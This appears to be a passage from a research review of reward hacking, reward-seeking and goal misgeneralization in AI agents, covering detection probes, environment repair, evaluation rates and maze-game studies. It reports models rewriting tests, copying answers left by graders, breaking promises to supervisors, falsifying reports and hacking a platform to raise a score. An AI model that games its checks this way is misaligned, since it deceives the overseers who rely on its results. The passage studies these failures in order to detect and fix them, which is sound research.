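To look for a related signal inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that were not about coding. One sentence in a pair might describe closing support tickets without fixing the problem, because a metric counts closed tickets, and the other might describe fixing it. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction and used the other 20 to check it. A response's shortcut score measures how far its activations point in that direction.

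The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate when the models could rewrite the tests, and stayed flat when they couldn't. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hack about 97 percent of the time. For control directions such as verbosity and formality, the figure was 51 to 57 percent. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely, which Wu and Tang interpret as a sign that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism. A few dozen sentence pairs per concept is thin evidence for that interpretation. The shortcut score is evidently a good detector, but because it rose together with hacking, these results don't show that it can give advance warning.

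The researchers then used the score to change the reward. They standardized it within each group of attempts, so that z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt exceeds the group's average. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

r′ = r · (1 − α / (1 + exp(−z)))

and otherwise it stays the same. Take a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1. With α = 1, its reward falls to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. With α = 2, it falls to −1.62. This probably explains why Phi's hacking rate was 84.0 percent at α = 1 and only 24.9 percent at α = 2. The drawback is that an honest solution with an above-average shortcut score loses its reward too.

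The table compares this method with several alternatives. The models could rewrite the tests during the evaluation that measured the hacking rate, but not during the one that measured the share of problems solved. All figures are percentages.

| Training condition | Phi: hacks | Phi: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
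| Shortcut direction removed from activations during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Fixed penalty per unit of shortcut score | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Reward multiplied as in the formula | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Loophole closed, no intervention | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered a general question about whether a response seemed to exploit the evaluator. The judge came within 7 to 9 points of the best method on hacking and easily beat the fixed penalty, which used the same shortcut scores as the formula. How the score entered the reward therefore mattered at least as much as access to activations.

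Removing the direction during generation did not stop most of the hacking. If hacking depended on that direction, removing it should have reduced hacking more, unless the models had learned to hack through another mechanism. The evidence that the direction detects hacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is part of their proximate mechanism.

### Three repairs compared

Closing the loophole worked better than any of the other repairs, as the last row of the table shows, but developers don't always know where the loopholes are. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than intervening on its activations, and say they left the loophole open as a stress test.

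In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a team at Tencent closed loopholes during training. They used 256 code repositories with eight kinds of weakness. A detector checked solutions that passed the tests for signs of hacking, such as edits to protected files. When it found one, the solution kept its reward, and another model wrote a patch for the environment. The system accepted the patch only if the task stayed the same, the exploit stopped working and a known good solution still passed. It also copied successful patches to similar repositories.

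Without intervention, 36.9 percent of attempts during training were hacks. Repairing the environment cut this to 0.06 percent, and penalizing hacks with the same detector cut it to 0.14 percent, which is practically as good. The models differed more in what they learned. On new tasks, the model trained with repairs found a genuine solution in at least one of eight attempts 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for the penalized model and 21.7 percent for the model trained with no intervention.

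False alarms may explain part of the difference, because a penalty takes reward away from valid solutions that the detector flags by mistake. In the repair system, a false alarm should change nothing, since a patch that blocks a valid solution should also block the known good one. Discarding the flagged tasks backfired, leaving only five of the 256 tasks by step 55, and 44.6 percent of attempts over the whole run were hacks.

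Lu and colleagues tested weaknesses that largely matched what their detector looked for, but weaknesses in real environments are less predictable. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before training and still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the correct fix in the project's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to attack the training environments, where it found many exploits that the developers' cleanup had missed. They repeated the process until the agent could find no more, though a more capable model might still find some.

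Changing the training recipe is the easiest of the three repairs, but in SimHack it only delayed hacking. It makes most sense when developers can stop training before hacking starts, or when a loophole is too hard to close. Otherwise, a team that understands an exploit well enough to detect it and simulate its spread can often remove it.

A different possible advantage of acting on representations is that the shortcut direction, which came from sentences about metrics and surveys, might detect exploits that nobody has listed. Wu and Tang tested it only on rewritten tests, so this has yet to be shown. If it does detect other exploits, the score might be most useful for identifying which environments developers should inspect.

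Two other repairs act on the model before or during training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training a model's character beforehand did not prevent the model from learning to hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training. Two models hacked freely with that instruction but almost never after it was removed.

### How often models hacked in 2026 evaluations

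Published rates of reward hacking range from zero to most attempts, depending on the model, the difficulty of the task and what counts as a hack. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that had an honest solution. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It copied the answers from a file that the grader had left nearby, which took two steps instead of about eight.

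Claude Sonnet 4.5 never hacked in these tests, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked in 13.9 percent of runs. The rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests reinforcement learning is an origin of the hacking, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Simple measures such as hiding the grader's files reduced the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the success rate. Some models that almost never hacked on the standard tasks hacked more often on harder versions.

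Reward hacking is more common on long or difficult tasks. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that agents cheated in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) cites another METR finding, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its runs on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Rogero also finds that studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more often.

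Frequent cheating makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take humans about 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's abilities.

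Two studies of Claude Opus 4.8 seem to contradict each other. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63 percent of the model's successful fixes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the existing fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks in an environment with no network access and no later versions of the code. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks, but Opus 4.8 did not.

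The difference may arise because Opus 4.8 uses an answer that is easy to reach but does not search a sealed system for one. Jain's figure comes from tests in which the model could reach the project's history and the internet, and its score dropped sharply when Jain's team restricted access to both. Gui also counts routine browsing of a project's history as honest work.

Gui believes that the other models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers, but did not retrain a model to test this. One of these models was a version of MiMo-V2.6, whose developers had worked hard to close the leaks. If Gui is right, either some leaks remained or the model learned to search before the developers closed them.

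## Whether models trained on reward come to seek it

A model that solves a coding problem without cheating may be trying to write a good program, or it may be trying to get a high score and have worked out that the grader would catch a cheat. During training, the two motives lead to the same code and score. They lead to different behavior only when the grader is missing, is easy to fool, or rewards something its designers don't want. A developer can therefore know everything about a model's data and reward and still not know how the model will behave in those cases.

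*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside a model that influence its output and stay much the same across situations. A model can have motivations in this sense without feeling anything. One of them is reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

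Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses a few short examples to distinguish them. A boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles because this earned points, so it hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A language model that could hard-code the answers to a test, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward even though counting hacks would not detect it.

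### What reward selects

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that a system trained on reward does not automatically aim at it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action, and that computation may contain nothing about reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its view. Rewards for picking up trash could produce this rule even if nothing in the system represents the scoring. *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, a model that memorizes a table of good actions for every training environment.

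Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is rare. Betley draws on the behavioral selection model, in which selection can strengthen or weaken any computation that influences an AI's actions. Computations that tend to accompany high reward gain influence, as Soubki and colleagues found for other traits using the Price equation. Thinking about the grader is one such computation, and it should increase reward wherever a capable model can work out what the grader favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal and lets a model do well in training without unnecessary reasoning. But the same is true of several other motives, so the argument makes reward-seeking plausible but doesn't favor it over them.

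Selection also needs something to start from. The research group Geodesic argues that when several motives earn the same reward, whichever was more common at the start tends to win. In its toy model, an AI picks option i with a probability pᵢ proportional to exp(θᵢ), and training changes θᵢ at a rate of

pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the option's reward and r̄ is the average reward. If two options earn the same above-average reward, the likelier one gets the larger push, which makes it likelier still.

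Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model fails in 90 percent of its attempts. It succeeds in 6 percent because it is trying to help the user and in 4 percent because it is trying to satisfy the grader. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so training pushes the model toward helpfulness by 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and toward reward-seeking by 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. By the time the model succeeds 99 percent of the time, helpfulness accounts for about 92 percent of its successes, up from 60 percent at the start. If we swap the two starting shares, the average score is the same at every step of training, but the model ends up as a reward-seeker.

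Starting tendencies matter less when one option earns more. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but has a hack that always works. If the model starts out equally likely to do either, it learns to hack. If hacking is rare enough at first, the model learns to work honestly but switches to the hack with enough further training. A few lucky attempts early on can also settle which option takes over.

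A toy model with three options is much simpler than a language model. Geodesic cites one experiment closer to practice, in which Barzdukas and colleagues used fine-tuning to mix different motives into language models and saw similar learning under reinforcement. The SimHack runs give reason for caution, though, because a higher initial hacking rate did not reliably bring hacking on sooner.

### Opposed beliefs about the grader

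To find out which motive a model has, researchers need situations where the possible motives would lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such situations by changing what models believed about their graders. They didn't rely on putting the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models often recognize this as a test. When they tried it on GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

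The researchers instead fine-tuned models on documents that another language model had written. The documents concerned trivial questions of Python coding style, such as whether to build a list with a compact "comprehension" or an ordinary loop. According to one invented script, OpenAI's graders regard comprehensions as a sign of expertise. In an invented transcript of a staff meeting, OpenAI's leadership declared double quotation marks a matter of core values. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, because a model might simply have copied any behavior they described.

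In early trials, the researchers taught a model the preference of only one party, and the results were useless. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might adopt the grader's favorite style because it assumes users like it too.

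The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If R₁ is the share of programs with comprehensions from the first copy and R₂ is the share from the second, the gap is

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. Measuring gaps in log-odds keeps them comparable even when a style is already very common or very rare.

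To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when they suited the grader but not users than in the reverse case. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, since the original model already favored the grader and training had moved it toward users. This explanation is plausible, but the results of the check are still mixed.

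### Four stages of one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. EU law was a control, since it should matter little to a programmer. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of six pairs, three matters of style and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

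The average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint in every pair that included the grader, while the average gap in the other pairs changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but smaller and less certain on two others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

Højmark and colleagues examined several other possible explanations for the growth, such as longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained it. One was that later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, and so revealed a preference for the grader that the model had all along. The steadiness of the other pairs alone does not rule this out.

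They then tested honesty instead of style. The documents now taught the model either that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the gaps in log-odds calculated from those rates.

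| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and broke the promise. It had broken the promise about as often before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do this. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its word in 91 percent of cases. Both sets of documents made the early model break the promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same difference between the early and late checkpoints.

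Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that outside researchers had trained to hack their rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to hack seems to encourage reward-seeking, but much more in one model than in the other.

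### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

The o3 experiment shows that reward-seeking grew during a run, but does not show why. *Physics of RL* suggests that the variety of training tasks may be one cause. In its toy model, an AI attempts each task either by reasoning about reward or by using skills specific to the task. Both approaches can become perfect with practice, and each improves faster the more the AI uses it. What the AI learns on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

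A simplified version with invented numbers shows why variety could matter. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about reward, and g the amount by which they currently outscore the others. Training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) · g. This rate is tiny when p is tiny, because training can only reinforce reasoning that actually occurs. Meanwhile, g shrinks toward zero as task-specific skills improve, so reward-seeking has to become dominant before its advantage disappears.

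Let B be the total push that reward-seeking receives before then, meaning the sum of g over time multiplied by the learning speed. If o stands for the odds of reward-seeking, p / (1 − p), then training raises the quantity

o − 1/o + 2 ln o

by exactly B. Suppose B is 20 for a single kind of task, and each additional kind adds 2 because reasoning about graders partly carries over. A model that starts with reward-seeking in 1 percent of its attempts then ends with 1.2 percent after training on one kind of task, 13 percent after 40 kinds and 96 percent after 60.

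In this model, reward-seeking that starts at a probability of 1 percent needs 46 kinds of task to pass 50 percent. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it needs 498 kinds, roughly ten times as many. This relationship is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the boundary in *Physics of RL* has the same shape. A low starting probability delays reward-seeking but cannot prevent it if developers keep adding new kinds of task.

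The example assumes that task-specific skills don't carry over between tasks at all. If they carried over as well as reward-seeking does, they would catch up sooner by the same factor, and variety would make no difference in this simplified version. In the full model, reward-seeking can also become more effective with practice. In that model's simulations, variety favored reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking began with an average advantage and carried over at least as well as task-specific skills.

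Both versions treat the two approaches as separate skills, which is doubtful, because a model that knows what a grader wants still needs to know how to write the program. One commenter on *Physics of RL* argued that if reward-seeking only draws on task-specific skills, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile, and training shouldn't favor reward-seeking. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked is also useful on almost every task, so training on varied tasks could favor that motive too. Which motive prevails would depend on which gets more reward and, if they tie, on which was more common at the start.

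Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Adding environments leaves less practice in each, which should hold back skills that are useful in only one.

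The team reports verifying the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines, which supports it as an account of how traits spread. But the o3 experiment does not test the framework's prediction about variety, because all four checkpoints came from the same run. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal computing power, some on few kinds of task and others on many, then measure reward-seeking in each copy. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small models in which researchers can set the initial tendency to seek reward.

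### What a measured motive adds

An explanation by origin could be that o3's training rewarded code that passed its graders. This is true of every checkpoint in the run, and it leaves open whether a model would break a promise if it thought the grader wanted honesty. The measurement of coding style, which tested choices about loops and quotation marks, was more useful. Højmark and colleagues used it to predict that beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty would have more effect on whether the late checkpoint deceived its supervisor than on whether the early one did, and they were right.

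A model's motive also matters for fixing its misbehavior. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests asking whether a change in training targets a model's actions or its motives. Developers usually respond to bad behavior by penalizing it, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may learn only that graders dislike this behavior in this setting, and keep the motive that produced it. Adding tasks on which reward-seeking and the intended goal lead to different actions may not help either, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader will still earn full reward.

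Contrastive fine-tuning shows that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, but it does not reveal the proximate mechanism, the computation connecting the two. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that comes closer to identifying this mechanism. Anthropic found internal representations in Claude Fable 5 that distinguish easily hacked environments from others, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

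Belief editing is also less precise than deleting a line from a prompt. Comparing two copies cancels out effects that both sets of documents share, such as drawing attention to honesty, but not effects that differ between the grader and the leadership. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about the leadership, a model with no interest in reward would still appear to seek it. In some environments, the models also seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small gap may reflect forgetting. The gap's growth from one checkpoint to the next is better evidence than the size of any single gap, because every checkpoint learned from the same kind of documents.

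The result may not apply to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one open model, and its training may have differed from o3's in relevant ways. Still, it counts against Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. To illustrate how badly reward-seeking can generalize, Meinke describes an incident in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so a general motive is a natural explanation, but a single incident can't show how common the motive is.

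It is also uncertain how far the o3 results apply to released models, which do get safety training. In an online exchange, one critic objected that released Claude models often recognize a trap and behave well. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, replied that this is because of their safety training, and that earlier checkpoints of Claude behave much as the o3 results would suggest. Both could be right, because safety training may replace the motive or only teach the model what safety graders reward. An earlier study by Schoen and colleagues gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, since their alignment training generalized significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

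## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Several motives can fit a language model's training equally well, and telling them apart takes elaborate experiments. It is easier in a video game, where researchers can move the goal and see where the agent goes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to measure how well trained agents handle new levels.

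In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and collecting it was the only way to earn reward. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Unlike a reward hacker, this agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on.

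Counting collected coins can hide the failure, because an agent that ignores coins still bumps into many of them. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing just 2 percent of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin when it was moved, and randomizing more levels helped further.

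### A correct reward is not enough

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more striking example of an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, incurring repeated penalties and doing far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

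When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent had lost skill, which is usually less harmful than competently pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent that does nothing useful gets about zero reward.

The training data can even contain evidence against the wrong goal. In another of Shah's games, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so it concentrated on shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. In training it had received points for apples and never for shields, but confusing the two had barely lowered its score. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without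 monsters, did not make this mistake.

Shah and colleagues also found a case that involved no reinforcement learning, in the language model Gopher. They gave it ten worked examples in which the model had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an arithmetic expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Evidence from more recent systems is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports only one weakly positive study of goal misgeneralization, in which the behavior may have been random or inconsistent.

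### Which wrong goal?

The failure in CoinRun has at least three true explanations. The coin was always at the end of the level in the training data, so nothing in the data separated the two. The objective gave the same reward to an agent that ran to the right as to one that looked for coins. And "move right" was apparently easier for the network to learn than "find the coin".

Explanations based on the training data and objective show only that the failure was possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Shah and colleagues say that their account cannot predict which goal an agent will learn. The same data and reward are compatible with an agent that heads for coins, for the right-hand side or for walls. Predicting which goal the agent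 will learn requires knowing what the network learns most readily.

Langosco and colleagues expected wrong goals to rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or to be achieved more often. This expectation fits one of their games, in which the agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. During training, it had picked up keys more often than it had opened chests, and picking up keys had been associated with reward.

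Even in CoinRun, describing the agent as having one goal is too simple. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, although both had trained on the same levels and reward.

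Another experiment shows that guesses about which cue an agent prefers can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests that it had learned color more readily than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found a different reason. The agents see an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it through either.

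When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. They had probably learned to detect the goal through the green grid, which made them look as if they had switched from color to shape. Which grid an agent used depended on the random seed, which set its initial weights and its training levels. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Researchers can therefore use an explanation based on what a network learns most easily to estimate the odds of a particular wrong goal, but not to predict the outcome of a single run with certainty.

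### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how good such predictions can be. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a given color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first over 100 episodes. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included colors and shapes that had never been goals.

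The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess player's rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the color of the maze walls, the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross later favored crosses over red things, while one trained on a red diamond favored red things over diamonds. In Langosco's maze, by contrast, agents mostly followed color. Image shrinking may partly explain the difference, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the images for the original agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20 percent of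 the time. There seems to be no general ranking of cues, so researchers have to measure their salience for each network and kind of image.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. The order of training mattered too when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that learned to reach red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

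Brown and Young explain these effects with a small simulation of training. Each color and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−v))

Training on a goal raises the values of its features until v reaches a set level. More salient features gain value faster, and in the fitted simulation the cross shape gains value about twice as fast as red.

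As a simplified example, suppose that all values start at zero, the set level is 1.5, and red and diamond are equally salient. Training on a red cross alone gives 1.0 to cross and 0.5 to red. Training on a red diamond first gives 0.75 each to red and diamond. A red cross is then worth 0.75 before the second stage begins, so that stage adds only 0.75, with 0.5 going to cross and 0.25 to red. Cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The agent would prefer a red diamond, now worth 1.75, to the red cross it trained on last. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

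To test the simulation, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They fitted one set of 57 parameters for all the agents and predicted each agent's choices from its training history. The table shows how often the simulation identified the preferred object, again leaving out near-ties.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
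|---|---|
| Full training history | 87.7% |
| Both stages, but not their order | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% |

Knowing the first stage evidently helps a great deal, but knowing the order adds little on average. When the researchers discounted episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy with the full history fell to 79.0 percent, so part of the simulation's success came from predicting whether an agent would reach either object.

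These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the parameters. The simulation's results on other agents are better evidence that it can predict. When they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the average error was 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full fit and 0.368 for random guessing. When they fitted the simulation only to agents with one stage of training and applied it to agents with two, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. The simulation therefore captured something about how goals combine that also held for a kind of training it was not fitted to.

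But all the agents had the same architecture, and Brown and Young trained each with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse an agent's preference, so some of the remaining errors may be due to chance, and no account of the training history could remove those.

### Finding the goal inside a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in the activations of one of Langosco's agents, a mouse trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two, and predicted its choice from three distances, such as the distance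 from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent. The agent thus seems to have had two goals, with nearby cheese more likely to activate the intended one.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the active spot followed the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though it was hard to steer to some places. Moving the cheese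 itself worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

This is strong evidence about the proximate mechanism, but it did not yield a repair, which would have to make the mouse seek the cheese more or the corner less. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese. Subtracting this vector worsened the misgeneralization, often making the mouse ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect on how often the mouse sought cheese. Similarly, adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

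### Going to the corner as a stage of learning

Mini's agent had finished training, so the study could not show how its two goals had developed. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues predicted from theory that agents would move from simple policies that score badly to complex ones that score well. They confirmed this in a similar game, which they studied more closely in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026).

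In the main version of the game, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Agents typically go through three stages. They first move up or left at random, whatever they see. Then they take a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way. Finally, they go to the cheese wherever it is. Agents thus typically pursue the wrong goal before they learn the right one, and an agent that never leaves the second stage misgeneralizes.

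The researchers measured what they call susceptibilities. Each one estimates how much the effective complexity of one part of the network would change if a given starting position became slightly more common in training. Even in the first stage, when the agents' actions did not yet depend on their observations, a few positions had susceptibilities that stood out. In these positions, the mouse was against a wall that led straight to the corner, and the cheese was one square from the corner along the other wall.

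The team suspected that these positions help agents switch from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese, and removed them from training. The share of runs that reached the final stage fell from 91.4 to 67.0 percent. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner instead lowered it only to 89.0 percent. This is a success for the inside view because the team used a measurement from early in training to identify examples that would matter later, even though the agents' behavior at that point did not reveal them.

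Susceptibilities also revealed changes that tests of behavior would miss. In the final stage, the agents' behavior hardly changed, but their networks kept getting simpler. However, susceptibilities were an incomplete guide to the mechanism. In one set of agents, steering was less effective at turning the mouse away from the cheese when the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese or below it, even in agents whose susceptibilities did not single out those directions.

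### Varied levels and minimax regret

The simplest fix is to train on more situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. This worked for the moved coins and the longer monster episodes, but in both cases the researchers knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, which learns to book restaurants because the user always met friends there. To apply the same fix, its designers would have needed to think of including a pandemic in training.

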